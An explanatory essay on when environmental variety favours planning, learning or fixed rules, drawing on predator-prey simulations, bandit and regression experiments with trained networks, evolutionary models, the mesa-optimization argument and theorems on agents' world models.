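The biggest problem for the comparison with AI is that the habit controller looks once and then moves without responding to new cues. A heuristic, or a trained network with no memory and no ability to plan, can respond at every step, for example by keeping an obstacle between the prey and the predator. The experiment therefore changed both whether the prey reacted to the predator during the trial and whether it simulated the future. Much of planning's advantage in patchy terrain could come from reacting.

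A lookup table shows how far reaction alone might go. In one fixed layout there are at most 225 × 225, or 50,625, combinations of prey and predator positions. A table with a good move for each could do about as well as the planner whenever the predator was in view, with no simulation at all. (When the predator was hidden, the prey would also need some memory of where it had been.)

The update rule also limited the habit controller's learning. As Mugan and MacIver describe it, an escape changes the weight of a sequence but a death does not. A sequence that worked once therefore keeps as much weight as an equally short one that works nearly every time. A controller that learned from failure would probably have done better.

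Espinosa and colleagues excluded trained networks because, they argue, such networks learn by losing many games, whereas a prey animal cannot learn from a fatal mistake. This argument is reasonable for a single animal's lifetime. But if training corresponds to evolution, the lost games represent the deaths of earlier animals, and a trained reactive network can fairly be compared with the planner.

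In *Of Mice and Machines*, Han, Espinosa and colleagues (2025) did train agents in a simulated copy of the mouse arena. Their main agent, TD-MPC2, learns a world model and uses it to plan, so the study doesn't supply the missing comparison either. The agent succeeded in about 80% of runs, against 86% for eight mice, but behaved very differently. The mice paused near the entrance in about 28% of runs and often kept to the walls, whereas the agent never waited and took direct routes that brought it dangerously close to the predator.

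Han and colleagues interpret this as a lack of self-preservation. A simpler explanation is that the agent was pursuing its reward, which penalized an air puff only as much as it rewarded reaching the goal. When they multiplied the penalties in training by 200 and discouraged states where the value of different actions varied widely, the agent waited in about 32% of runs. Its average run lengthened from 7.1 steps to 13.9, close to the mice's 14.0. The agent had a planning algorithm both before and after the change, so reckless behaviour is poor evidence that an agent can't plan.

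### What a level generator would need

Of the 200 layouts with different amounts of clutter in the 2020 study, 140 were in the open or packed bands, where replaying old paths worked about as well as planning. A generator could produce millions more layouts like those and still give an agent little reason to plan. In these simulations, planning was most useful when the prey could see far, cover could hide either animal, and the predator's moves could turn a good route into a bad one.

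Planning beat habit even within a single patchy layout, where the obstacles, the goal and the predator's rules stayed the same from trial to trial and only the predator's position and movements varied. Because the habitat did not have to change, the result offers little support for Potts's variability selection. It is closer to the older savanna explanations he opposed, and Mugan and MacIver connect it to the mixed grassland and woodland where early human relatives lived. Their evidence for that connection is thin. They show that the spacing of vegetation in satellite images of Botswana's Okavango Delta resembles the layouts that favoured planning.

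A new layout for every episode would add a different pressure. The 50,625-entry table works for one grid and is useless on the next, so an agent would need either reactions that carry over between layouts or the ability to plan. The simulations can't show which of these training would produce, because Mugan and MacIver programmed the planner themselves. (Some networks do learn to plan, as later experiments with the puzzle game Sokoban suggest.)

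Designers could still use the method to check a generator before a long training run. They could compare a planner with a well-trained reactive agent on a sample of the generator's levels, penalising the planner for the computation it uses. If the two score about the same, more levels of the same kind probably won't favour planning.

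## When variety produces learning and when it produces a fixed rule

Variety favours learning only if the world changes at the right times, as the behavioural ecologist David Stephens argued in 1991. *On the Evolution of Learning* (Bergman and Feldman, 1994) summarises his conclusion that learning is useful for events that change between generations but are regular within one.

A bee that lives for one summer, for example, benefits from learning which colour of flower holds nectar if that colour changes from summer to summer but stays the same within each one. If the colour changes every few minutes, what the bee learns is out of date before the bee can use it. An environment that changes very quickly can therefore favour a fixed rule, just as one that never changes does.

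Dunlap and Stephens developed the idea in 2009. Lange and Sprekeler (2020), in *Learning Not to Learn*, credit this line of work with showing that both the amount of change and its predictability affect selection for learning. Dunlap and Stephens also tested the idea on fruit flies, pairing an unpleasant taste with a colour or an odour over dozens of generations. According to *Origins of Knowledge*, they found support for the hypothesis that the reliability of an association in a species' past shapes what its members learn.

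The discussion so far leaves out how long learning takes and what the learner gives up in the meantime. Lange and Sprekeler included both in a game simple enough to solve on paper, then checked whether trained networks behave as the solution predicts.

### A safe arm and a risky arm

The game is a two-armed bandit, in which an agent repeatedly chooses between two arms. One arm always gives a reward of 0. The other, risky arm gives random rewards around an average, μ, which stays the same throughout a lifetime but differs between lifetimes. Across lifetimes, μ follows a normal distribution with a mean of −1, so the risky arm is usually the worse choice. The agent can find out whether the current lifetime is an exception only by pulling the risky arm.

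Three quantities define a version of the game:

- Ecological uncertainty, σₚ, is the standard deviation of μ across lifetimes. When it is small, the safe arm is almost always better. When it is large, the odds are close to even.
- Task complexity, σₗ, is the standard deviation of single payouts around μ. Noisier payouts mean that the agent needs more pulls to estimate μ.
- Lifetime, T, is the number of pulls the agent gets.

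Lange and Sprekeler consider an agent that pulls the risky arm n times, estimates μ, and then keeps to whichever arm looks better. The best n is

$$n^{*} = \arg\max_n \Big[-n + \mathbb{E}\big[(T-n)\,\mu\,p(\hat\mu>0)\big]\Big]$$

The first term is the price of exploring, since each exploratory pull loses 1 on average. The second is what the agent earns on its remaining T − n pulls. It earns μ on each of them if its estimate, $\hat\mu$, is above zero, and nothing otherwise because it returns to the safe arm. The estimate itself is a weighted average of what the agent expected beforehand (−1) and the average payout it has seen, $\bar r$:

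$$\hat\mu = \frac{-1/\sigma_p^2 + n\,\bar r/\sigma_l^2}{1/\sigma_p^2 + n/\sigma_l^2}$$

In this game, the expected gain on each later pull works out as

$$g = s\,\varphi(1/s) - \Phi(-1/s), \qquad s^2 = \frac{\sigma_p^4}{\sigma_p^2+\sigma_l^2/n}$$

where φ is the height of the standard bell curve at a point, Φ is the area under it to the left of that point, and s is the spread of the estimates that agents would reach in different lifetimes. Exploring n times is then worth −n + (T − n)g in total, compared with 0 for an agent that never touches the risky arm.

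### When one pull is enough

If payouts have no noise, a single pull reveals μ exactly and s equals σₚ. With σₚ = 1, the gain per later pull is 0.242 − 0.159, or about 0.083. The risky arm is better in only 16% of lifetimes, but an agent that has tried it once can keep using it in those lifetimes and avoid it in the rest. Over 100 pulls, exploring nets −1 + 99 × 0.083, or about +7.2. Over 10 pulls, it nets −1 + 9 × 0.083, or about −0.25, so an agent with such a short lifetime does better if it never tries the risky arm.

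| σₚ | Lifetimes in which the risky arm is better | Gain per later pull | Net over 10 pulls | Net over 100 pulls | Pulls needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 31% | 0.40 | +2.6 | +38 | about 4 |
| 1 | 16% | 0.083 | −0.25 | +7.2 | about 13 |
| 0.5 | 2.3% | 0.0042 | −0.96 | −0.58 | about 237 |
| 0.25 | 0.003% | 0.0000018 | −1.0 | −1.0 | about 560,000 |

In the bottom row, exploring is not worthwhile in any lifetime that Lange and Sprekeler consider, although it would be in a long enough one. The gain per pull shrinks much faster than the variety does. Halving σₚ from 1 to 0.5 makes the gain about twenty times smaller.

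The same calculation applies when conditions change within a lifetime. If the game draws a new μ every 10 pulls, a lifetime of 100 pulls consists of ten short problems, and exploring loses about 0.25 in each. Lange and Sprekeler suspect that how long conditions stay the same has much the same effect as lifetime does in their game, which would bring Stephens's second condition into their model.

An artificial agent that must act to get information gives up reward while it explores, even if observing and computing don't reduce its reward. That loss alone can make it better for a short-lived agent not to explore.

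### Noise and the sharp boundary

Noisy rewards reduce the benefit of exploration, which disappears abruptly as noise increases. With σₚ = 1 and 100 pulls, the best plan under moderate noise (σₗ = 1) is to make two exploratory pulls, for an average net gain of about 2.3. When σₗ reaches 2, any amount of exploration loses more reward than it gains on average, even though the risky arm is still better in 16% of lifetimes.

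Close to the boundary, the formula gives two peaks, one at zero exploratory pulls and one at two or three. With σₗ = 1.5, an agent that never explores gets 0. One exploratory pull brings the total to −0.22, two to +0.17, three to +0.18 and four to −0.11. One pull is worse than none because a single noisy payout rarely gives the agent enough evidence to change its choice. At a slightly higher noise level, about 1.55, the best number of pulls drops from two or three straight to zero.

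(Lange and Sprekeler fix the number of exploratory pulls in advance. An agent free to give up after one terrible payout would do at least as well, so the true boundary probably lies a little further out.)

Agents therefore end up with a fixed rule either when the same choice is best in nearly every lifetime, or when the best choice varies and would be valuable to know but takes too long to find. Most accounts of instinct concentrate on behaviour that always works. Lange and Sprekeler add that behaviour too slow to learn should also be inborn.

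### A thousand networks near the boundary

To see whether training finds these solutions, Lange and Sprekeler trained networks with memory by meta-reinforcement learning. At each step, the network received its previous action, the previous payout and a clock reading. They trained networks across a grid of values for σₚ and σₗ, then tested them on games where the risky arm always averaged −1, so every pull of it counted as exploration. The networks explored roughly as much as the formula gives. Where the formula gives no exploration, they always took the safe arm, and the boundary between exploring and not exploring moved with lifetime length as predicted.

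In one setting just inside the region where learning is optimal, training 1,000 networks that differed only in their random starting weights produced two types. Some never pulled the risky arm, while the rest explored and adapted. In settings further from the boundary, all 1,000 behaved alike.

The two peaks make the split unsurprising. Training changes a network in small steps, and a network that explores only a little does better by exploring less. Once it stops pulling the risky arm, it no longer receives the payouts that would show that exploring is worthwhile. Two training runs with the same variety, rewards and algorithm can therefore produce one network that learns and another that follows a fixed rule, so a single run near the boundary is weak evidence of which outcome the environment favours.

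Researchers can tell the two types of network apart by testing them in a lifetime where the fixed rule is wrong. In the 84% of lifetimes where the safe arm is the right choice (with σₚ = 1), both types end up choosing it. Networks trained well inside the learning region settled into one of two states of internal activity, depending on which arm was better. A network trained well inside the other region settled into a single state and kept choosing the safe arm even when the risky one paid more.

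Lifetime also mattered in a less artificial task, a maze of 6 by 6 cells with three rewards the agent couldn't see. The smallest was always in the same cell, the medium one could be in any of 5 cells, and the largest could be in any of 11 cells along the far edges. Each time the agent reached a reward, it returned to the start and could set out again. Agents trained in episodes of 10 moves walked to the small reward over and over. Those trained in episodes of 20 moves searched for the medium reward first, and those trained in episodes of 50 moves searched for the large one.

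The generator was the same every time, so variety alone can't explain the difference. Agents also did worse the more the test episodes differed in length from the training ones. Lange and Sprekeler point out that a robot which must adapt quickly to avoid damage needs training on short episodes, but these push it towards not learning at all.

They also describe the maze agents as showing signs of model-based behaviour, because the agents took a shorter route to the large reward once they had found it and switched to the small one when too little time remained. They may be right, but the switch is weak evidence of planning, since a network that can track the time could have just learned the rule "late in the episode, take the nearest reward".

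### How many tasks before a general method appears

Lange and Sprekeler varied how different the tasks were. In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) kept this difference fixed and varied the number of tasks. They used transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, and a statistics problem whose best possible answers are known.

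Raventós and colleagues trained a network on tasks that each have a hidden rule, a list of eight numbers **w**. The network sees pairs of an input **x**, also eight numbers, and an output y, which is **w**·**x** plus noise. It has to predict each new y from the pairs so far, up to 16. The researchers drew a pool of M rules from a normal distribution, trained the network on that pool alone, then froze its weights and tested it on new rules from the same distribution.

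Two methods serve as yardsticks. The specialised method knows the M training rules and averages them, giving more weight to the rules that fit the examples:

$$\hat{\mathbf w} = \sum_{i=1}^{M} p_i\,\mathbf w^{(i)}, \qquad p_i \propto \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_j \big(y_j - \mathbf w^{(i)}\!\cdot \mathbf x_j\big)^2\Big)$$

No method can do better on the training pool. The general method, ridge regression, ignores the pool and computes a rule directly from the examples, where **X** holds the inputs seen so far and **y** the outputs:

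$$\hat{\mathbf w} = (\mathbf X^{\mathsf T}\mathbf X + \sigma^2 \mathbf I)^{-1}\mathbf X^{\mathsf T}\mathbf y$$

This is the best method for rules drawn afresh from the whole curve.

With up to about 64 training rules, the network's error closely matched that of the specialised method, which was low on rules from the pool and high on new ones. With more rules, the network gradually behaved more like ridge regression. Giving it more practice on the same pool produced the clearest evidence of a threshold. When the pool held fewer than about 16,000 to 33,000 rules (between 2¹⁴ and 2¹⁵), extra practice eventually made the network more specialised. With a larger pool, extra practice made it more general, even though it still saw no new rules.

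Below the threshold, the network uses its examples to work out which familiar rule applies, so unlike the bandit agent that always takes the safe arm, it is plastic and has a working memory of the episode. But it can't handle a rule that wasn't in its training. An agent that improves over its first few attempts at a task may therefore only be recognising the task. To tell recognition from learning, researchers need test tasks that are clearly unlike any in training. Raventós and colleagues made some by blending pairs of training rules. At the midpoint between two rules, a network trained on 32 rules did badly, one trained on about 1,000 did better, and one trained on about 33,000 did as well as ridge regression.

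Above the threshold, the network learned a general method, which is odd because the specialised method would still have scored better in training. The network's limited capacity to store the pool accurately doesn't alone explain this, since it also beat a blurred version of the specialised method with the best possible amount of blur. Raventós and colleagues suspect that something in the training process favours simpler solutions. Penalising large weights lowered the threshold, which fits that suspicion, though it also made performance worse.

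In the bandit task, the best strategy for the training distribution mostly predicted what the networks would do, but in the regression experiments, the best strategy for the training pool was a poor predictor above the threshold, and what training could easily find mattered more.

Three further results affect how far the threshold might carry over to other systems:

- **Harder tasks:** The threshold rose from roughly 2¹⁴ rules to 2¹⁵ and 2¹⁶ as the number of dimensions went from 8 to 16 and 32. That is a modest increase, because the range of possible rules grows exponentially.
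- **Larger networks:** A smaller transformer had a threshold of only 2¹¹ to 2¹² rules, and making it deeper or wider raised the threshold. Widening the larger model had no effect, so the trend may level off.
- **Training time:** Below the threshold, the small network first moved towards the general method and then away from it. Each doubling of the pool delayed the turning point by a factor of about 1.4. A developer who stopped training early could mistake a passing phase for a lasting ability.

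The numbers probably don't transfer to other settings. Even the "new" tasks were linear rules drawn from a familiar normal distribution, and the network was given its examples, so it never had to give up reward to get them. Raventós and colleagues also acknowledge that it is hard to say what counts as one task in a large body of text. The same difficulty applies to levels in a video game.

### Tolerance, mutation and places to live

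The networks in both experiments trained one at a time, but a population under natural selection can also respond to variability by spreading into different habitats or mutating faster. *Plasticity and Evolvability Under Environmental Variability* (Nisioti and Moulin-Frier, 2022) models these options with a very simple organism.

Each individual inherits three numbers, which set the environmental condition it prefers, its tolerance of other conditions, and its mutation rate. Its fitness follows a bell curve centred on the preferred condition, with the tolerance as the standard deviation. Because the area under the curve is fixed, doubling the tolerance halves the peak, so generalists are never as fit as specialists in the specialists' preferred conditions. The world has between 1 and 100 niches, which differ slightly in condition and all follow the same climate. Richer niches hold more individuals.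 In the standard version of the model, individuals compete only within a niche, and fitter ones are more likely to reproduce.

With one niche and a steady climate, tolerance fell almost to nothing, as most theories would predict. With many poor niches it persisted, although the climate never changed. An individual could reproduce in any niche it could survive in, so wide tolerance gave it more chances. When Nisioti and Moulin-Frier made all individuals compete in one pool, tolerance collapsed again. Potts thinks versatility could not evolve in a stable habitat, and in this model a patchwork of habitats can have some of the effect he attributes to climate.

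When the climate swung up and down, populations with 100 niches survived small swings at any speed and medium swings only if they were slow. Large, fast swings wiped them out. Survivors of large, slow swings kept both their tolerance and their mutation rates high. When the climate varied randomly, populations with a single pool of competitors soon went extinct, while those that competed within niches could survive.

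Channon (2012), in *Testing the Variability Selection Hypothesis*, reached a compatible result with simulated individuals that had to match a string of binary digits, which changed faster and faster over the run. Increasing variability was enough to give learners an advantage over populations that relied on genetic evolution alone, but learners could also gain that advantage without it. Copying others beat individual learning when both were available. In a version where populations could collapse, however, copying succeeded only if individual learning had come first.

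Unlike Channon's individuals, those in the 2022 model don't learn. They inherit the range of conditions they can tolerate. The model therefore helps to explain when generalists survive, but it doesn't show whether they would be learners.

### One hundred and five fluctuating environments

Most simulations of this kind use a single pair of alternating environments, so their conclusions might hold only for that pair. *The variability of evolvability* (Petak, Frati and colleagues, 2025, *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*) tested 105 pairs.

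Each digital organism was a row of 22 cells that shared one network of genes. As the organism developed, the network repeatedly updated every cell based on its own state and its neighbours', producing a two-dimensional pattern. Fitness measured how closely this pattern matched a target, on a scale from 0 to 1. The targets came from cellular automata, simple rules that turn one row of black and white cells into the next. The two targets in a pair shared a rule but began from different rows, and the organism began from the same row as its current target. In each generation of 1,000 organisms, the best 100 survived and produced the rest of the next generation. The target switched every 300 generations for 10,000 generations, while control populations kept a single target.

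Switching had no consistent effect on the highest fitness that a population reached, raising it for some pairs and lowering it for others. However, it generally raised average fitness, and in the 15 pairs that Petak and colleagues studied more closely, it made organisms more robust to mutations. They suggest that the next switch displaces a population from a narrow peak, so populations end up on broad peaks, where most mutants still do reasonably well.

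They tried several explanations for the difference between pairs. Neither the overlap between the targets nor their difficulty predicted whether switching would raise maximum fitness. The benefit of a random jolt (a burst of extra mutation or a few generations of selection for a random target) didn't predict it either, although jolts helped more reliably than switching did. The spread of mutants' scores predicted it reasonably well. Just before a switch, the team mutated the best organism and scored the mutants on the coming target. Switching tended to help when those scores varied widely, and this accounted for about half of the differences between pairs after the team excluded two outliers. With the automaton called rule 54, many mutants were already better suited to the next environment. With rule 122, evolution in one environment had left the population stuck in the other, because nearly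 all the mutants scored the same and selection had no differences to act on.

The way populations coped also varied. Under rules 50 and 70, they evolved plasticity, meaning that a single gene network could produce either target depending on the starting row. Some of these networks also produced the right pattern from new starting rows, which suggests that they had encoded something close to the underlying rule. They had evolved in only two environments, whereas the transformers needed thousands of tasks before they handled new ones well. Generalization evidently doesn't always require many environments, if one mechanism works in all of them and evolution can produce it.

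This plasticity is developmental and involves no learning, because the starting row indicates which environment the organism is in. Petak and colleagues removed this cue by keeping the starting row the same and switching the automaton's rule. Average fitness still rose, but maximum fitness generally fell slightly.

Under rules 54 and 30, each organism suited only one target, but the populations became faster at switching because a growing share of mutants were fitter after each change. *Coping with seasons* (Petak, Frati and colleagues, 2023), an earlier paper from the Vermont team, found that populations almost always first evolved "diversifying" bet-hedgers, which spread their risk by producing varied offspring. "Conservative" bet-hedgers, which produce one all-round type, eventually replaced them, possibly because their gene networks were more robust.

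In the University of Vermont's *One and done not enough PNAS study challenges traditional biological research*, Nick Cheney, a computer scientist on the team, compares the work to online continual learning, in which an AI system keeps learning as its tasks change. Online continual learning matches the study better than ordinary training on procedurally generated levels does, because ordinary training mixes the levels and so has no long periods under the same conditions.

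ScienceAlert's *New evidence reveals evolution itself may actually be evolving* also describes faster re-adaptation, in digital populations that Kumawat and colleagues studied in 2025. These populations kept moving between new and familiar environments. Their mutations increased a thousandfold, and they settled where single mutations could switch them from one way of life to another. Individuals became no more flexible, but their descendants could change quickly. The AI counterpart would be a network that needs very little retraining to handle a new task. Tests with frozen weights would not detect this ability.

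## Arguments that varied tasks favour agents that plan or model their world

The bandit and regression networks learned without needing to plan. Some theorists nevertheless expect varied tasks to favour planners, because one general search procedure is more compact than a separate rule for every task. Others have proved that any agent good enough at a wide range of goals must encode an accurate model of its world. These proofs are more rigorous than the compactness argument, but they concern world models, which an agent can have without planning.

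### Search as the compact solution

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, compare two ways of arriving at good behaviour. Training can work out the right responses in advance and store them in the weights, or it can produce a mesa-optimizer, a network that searches for a good response when it meets the task. They measure both kinds of work in bits, where each bit halves the set of policies still under consideration. (A policy is an agent's complete way of choosing actions.)

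Suppose training can do P bits of work on N kinds of task, each of which needs a completely different policy. Building a network that can do x bits of searching for itself uses up f(x) bits. The rest goes into stored rules, shared out among the tasks, so the total for each task is

$$\frac{P-f(x)}{N}+x$$

The stored part is divided by N, but the search part is not, because the network can direct all its searching at whichever task it faces. For illustration, let P be 10,000 and f(x) be x²:

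| Kinds of task (N) | Bits per task from stored rules alone | Best amount of search (x) | Bits per task with search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 0.5 | 10,000 |
| 20 | 500 | 10 | 505 |
| 100 | 100 | 50 | 125 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 100 | 100 |

Search adds 1% to the total with 20 kinds of task and multiplies it by ten with 1,000. The transition would be more abrupt if a search procedure did nothing until most of it was in place. If the first 2,000 bits used to build it brought no benefit, search would be worth having only with about 90 or more kinds of task.

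Hubinger and colleagues also argue that, because training tends to favour simple networks, it could produce search even without varied tasks. A method for finding a route through any maze takes less space to describe than the full list of turns for one long maze. If the pressure towards simplicity were strong enough, training on a single maze could therefore produce a network that can solve any maze.

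The AI safety researcher Richard Ngo makes a broader but weaker claim in AXRP's *First Principles of AGI Safety with Richard Ngo* (2022). He says an agent in a narrow domain can memorise heuristics, but long tasks, a wide range of environments or scarce data all require something that gets "more out of less". That could be search or a good set of general rules.

### Where the argument could fail

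The argument depends on a bias towards simple models, which gradient descent may not have strongly enough. Hubinger and colleagues think evolution is under pressure to compress because DNA specifies a brain only indirectly, whereas gradient descent sets every weight directly. Gradient descent still has some bias towards simple functions, and developers often add a penalty on large weights, but whether this favours search depends on what counts as simple. A search procedure is short when written as a loop, but a network without loops has to represent every step separately. Hubinger and colleagues conjecture that the smallest possible circuit for a task is never a mesa-optimizer.

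Limited capacity matters because a network with room for every rule has less need to compress them. In the regression experiments, enlarging the small transformer meant that it needed more tasks before it adopted the general method. But size alone is a poor guide to whether a network will learn a general method, because a network can also be too small to contain a search procedure. Hubinger and colleagues expect larger models to make mesa-optimizers more likely for that reason.

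The tasks must differ in detail but share some structure. In the formula, N is the number of different policies, not levels, so if one wall-following rule solves a million mazes, N is 1. At the other extreme, randomly assigned labels share no structure that a general method could use. Chess lies between these cases because its positions vary enormously under fixed rules.

Search also takes computation at run time. A network that must answer at once has few steps to compare alternatives, so penalising slow answers favours rules worked out during training. Memory makes search easier because the network can carry intermediate results from one step to the next. Hubinger and colleagues thought most models of their day would consist of finely tuned heuristics, because developers used far more computation to train them than to run them. This argument is weaker for language models that write out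 long chains of reasoning before they act.

Finally, training can produce a search procedure only if it can get there through small improvements. A partial procedure may not improve performance at all, in which case gradient descent won't push the network towards a complete one. The bandit networks that never pulled the risky arm were stuck in a similar way.

Hubinger and colleagues reported no experiments. They called the formula a toy model and expected mesa-optimization mainly in systems more advanced than those of 2019. If they are right about variety, developers could make mesa-optimizers less likely by training many specialised systems on narrow tasks instead of one general system.

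### Whether training can get there

Ngo's *Environments as a bottleneck in AGI development* (2020) also focuses on whether training can reach a solution. For any training environment, Ngo asks how much an agent with artificial general intelligence (AGI) would outperform the alternatives, and how easily training would find one. An environment could strongly reward general intelligence, yet every training run could get stuck at narrow skills. Under Ngo's easy paths hypothesis, many environments lead training to general intelligence without much difficulty, whereas under the hard paths hypothesis few do, even among those that combine many separate tasks.

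Ngo takes the hard paths hypothesis seriously because of AI's history. Researchers once expected chess to require general intelligence, but the programs that mastered chess, Go and StarCraft could do nothing else. Training on more tasks may not solve this problem, because a training score measures performance only on the training tasks.

Nobody designed our ancestors' environment to produce intelligence, but Ngo argues that undesigned environments that do so could still be very rare, because only intelligent observers can ask the question and they will always find that their own environment was suitable. Human origins are also weak evidence for the power of a variable climate, since one success can't show how often changing habitats produce general intelligence. Ngo lists many other possible contributors, including large groups, cooked meat, long childhoods, teaching and dexterous fingers.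 If all of these were needed together, variability would have achieved little by itself.

He offers a thought experiment in place of the missing data. Give some animal species as many neurons as a human has, at no cost in energy or weight, and let its brain evolve for a hundred million years. Ngo expects that most species would become better at what they already do, but would never discover scientific laws. (This is his intuition, and he admits that it isn't free of the observer problem either.)

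One commenter objected that environments were not holding the field back, arguing that a lack of simulators had not delayed progress on Go and that low scores on Procgen were not due to too few levels. Ngo conceded that his claim was much weaker for the present than for the coming decades. He also agreed that GPT-3's considerable generality after training on ordinary text was evidence that the environment mattered less than he had thought. Redwood Research's *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale* is sceptical of a related idea, that better environments for reinforcement learning will speed up AI progress beyond its existing trend.

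### Changing worlds and causal models

Formal results start from an agent that is already competent and derive what it must have learned, which avoids the question of what training can reach. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, consider a world of variables that influence one another, such as a disease, a cough and a test result. The agent sees some of these variables and makes one decision. The researchers then shift the world, for example by fixing a variable's value or adding noise to it, and tell the agent what they changed. The agent must decide well without retraining.

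They require that its regret stay within δ for every shift σ in a large set:

$$\mathbb{E}^{\pi_\sigma}[U] \ge \mathbb{E}^{\pi^*_\sigma}[U]-\delta$$

Here U is the agent's reward, $\pi_\sigma$ is its policy after the shift, and $\pi^*_\sigma$ is the best possible policy. If the bound holds, the agent's decisions determine an approximate causal model of everything that affects the reward. The model specifies which variables influence which, and with what probabilities. For small δ, the model's errors grow in proportion to δ, and it may omit weak influences.

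The proof finds the shift at which the agent's decision changes. Suppose a doctor should treat a patient only if the chance of disease exceeds 50%. An experimenter tells her that someone has infected a random fraction q of the patients, and raises q until she starts treating. If she starts at q = 0.375, the experimenter can calculate the ordinary disease rate p from her choices alone, because 0.375 + 0.625p = 0.5 gives p = 0.2.

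The doctor's decisions can similarly show whether she knows that disease causes coughing, and not the reverse. If the experimenter makes every patient cough by blowing pepper around the ward and tells her so, she should stop treating a cough as evidence of disease. A doctor who had memorised only that coughing patients are often ill would keep treating it as evidence.

The theorem applies to all worlds of this kind except the few with finely balanced probabilities, but it requires the agent to be robust to shifts in every variable. It also assumes that the agent's decision doesn't change the world, which is true of diagnosis but not of walking through a maze. Richens and Everitt expect the result to extend to tasks like the maze.

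### Many goals in one world

In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) let the agent's actions change the world, but keep the world's rules fixed and vary the goals. Their environment has a finite number of states and at least two actions. Taking action a in state s leads to state s′ with a probability $P_{ss'}(a)$ that never changes, and the agent can reach every state from every other. The agent sees the state exactly, and its policy is deterministic, so the same history and goal always produce the same action.

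The simplest goals are to reach a given state, or take a given action, now, at the next step or eventually. More complex goals chain these together in order, or offer alternatives joined by "or". A maintenance robot, for instance, might have to complete a sequence of repairs or find an engineer. The depth of a goal, n, is the number of subgoals in its longest chain. For every goal ψ up to that depth, the agent's chance of success must come within a factor of 1 − δ of the best achievable:

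$$P(\psi\mid\pi)\ \ge\ (1-\delta)\,\max_{\pi'}P(\psi\mid\pi')$$

Richens and colleagues prove that someone who can query such a policy can estimate every transition probability, with an error of at most

$$\big|\hat P_{ss'}(a)-P_{ss'}(a)\big|\le\sqrt{\frac{2P_{ss'}(a)\,(1-P_{ss'}(a))}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

For a transition with a true probability of 0.7, an agent with a δ of 0.1 and a depth of 101 yields an estimate within about 0.07 of the true value. With a δ of 0.9, the maximum error rises to about 0.2, but raising the depth to 1,001 reduces it to about 0.065. An agent that often fails must therefore still encode an accurate model if it meets the bound set by δ on long enough goals.

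A lever example shows how the recovery works. Each pull turns on a light with a probability of 0.7, which the experimenter doesn't know. The experimenter gives the agent a goal it can meet in either of two ways: press the left button and then get at most r lights in ten pulls, or press the right button and then get more than r. The agent has to choose a button before it starts pulling, so it has to bet on whether it will get more than r lights.

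When r is 6, the best choice is the right button, because the chance of more than six lights is 65%. When r is 7, the best choice is the left, because the chance of at most seven is 62%. The experimenter sees the agent switch between 6 and 7 and can infer that the probability is between about 0.65 and 0.74. With 100 pulls, the range would be roughly a tenth as wide. A less competent agent's choices give a less precise estimate. If δ were 0.5, the agent could pick the worse button at both 6 and 7, and the switch could come at 6, 7 or 8.

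The proof needs only n goals like these for each transition, out of an enormous set of possible goals. Richens and colleagues relaxed the assumptions further in an experiment with a random environment of 20 states and 5 actions. Their trained agents failed some goals completely, which makes the guaranteed bound meaningless. The recovered models were still accurate on average, and became more accurate as the agents mastered deeper goals.

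### What the theorems leave out

Training on procedurally generated levels fits neither theorem exactly. The levels differ, like the worlds in the 2024 result, but the agent's actions also change its surroundings, as in the 2025 result. Richens and colleagues show that an agent needs more knowledge to handle varied worlds than varied goals. In a fixed world, it can pursue any goal without knowing which of two simultaneous variables causes the other, but it may need to know this once somebody interferes with one of them.

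The 2025 theorem does not apply to agents with only immediate goals. Richens and colleagues prove separately that if every goal must be met straight after the first action, an optimal policy needn't reveal anything about the transition probabilities. The agent needs to know which action is best, but not how likely it is to work. A generator whose levels always have a visible good next move may therefore create little need for a world model.

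The theorem also doesn't imply that an agent uses its model to plan. An agent could choose its actions from a giant table that lists the best action for every goal and every history up to some length. An experimenter could recover the lever's probability from the table exactly as before, although the agent only looks up answers and never simulates a pull. Richens and colleagues state clearly that they have shown that the policy contains a model, not that the agent plans with it. The model may also omit rare events, since an agent can ignore them and still meet the bound.

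Richens and colleagues' theorem describes what an animal must know if it is competent at many long goals, but it does not explain why selection would favour that competence. They therefore go too far in suggesting that their result could remove the need for theories in which uncertain resources or complex societies drove the evolution of advanced cognition. In their account, simple either-or navigation tasks would be enough if an animal had to get them right first time or die. But an animal that faces the same few problems all its life can survive with rules specific to those problems. Uncertain food or demanding companions could be the reason an animal faces many different problems.

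### Extensions from 2026

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the 2025 theorem to random policies with a δ below one half. The lever game illustrates the kind of reasoning it uses. At r = 6, an agent that chooses a button by tossing a coin succeeds half the time, which is 77% of the best achievable, so a δ of 0.25 would permit it. But at r = 9, the left button succeeds 97% of the time, and the same agent falls far short. Estimates from random policies are less accurate than those from deterministic ones, but the error still falls towards zero as goals get deeper. The paper also covers agents that can't see the whole state, and reduces the set of goals that agents must master.

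*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) replaces the requirement to do well on every goal with a limit on average regret over a set of test goals. This is more realistic but gives a weaker guarantee, because part of the permitted error depends only on average regret and doesn't shrink as goals get deeper.

Nayebi's results on hidden information are closer to the problem of a changing habitat. If two histories currently look the same but call for different bets, an agent with low regret must have memory that distinguishes them, as the mangabeys had for empty fig trees. If the tests come from several regimes with different rules, a competent agent must also keep track of which regime it is in. These results apply only to distinctions that affect the agent's score, so an agent need not represent the colour of a maze's walls if the colour never affects its score.

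Some developers already cite the theorem as a reason to build world models. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) describes world modelling as a missing piece for language-model agents and trains a model to predict how an agent's environment will respond. This may well be a good idea, but the theorem gives it limited support, because it implies that a sufficiently general agent already has a world model, not that adding one will make an agent general.

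### The case for many narrow rules

Other researchers expect training to produce many rules, each tied to the situations in which it helped. Shard theory, which Quintin Pope and Alex Turner proposed in 2022, applies this idea to motivation. The theory holds that reward strengthens whatever computations led to it, so an agent acquires many influences on its decisions, active in different contexts, instead of one objective that it pursues everywhere. Such an agent might still plan, but different influences would shape its plans at different times.

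Gradient descent seems well suited to building such collections of rules. A rule that helps on a few levels raises the score immediately, whereas a search procedure raises it only once several parts work together. Rules are also quick to run, and several partial rules can combine to handle a situation that none of them fits exactly.

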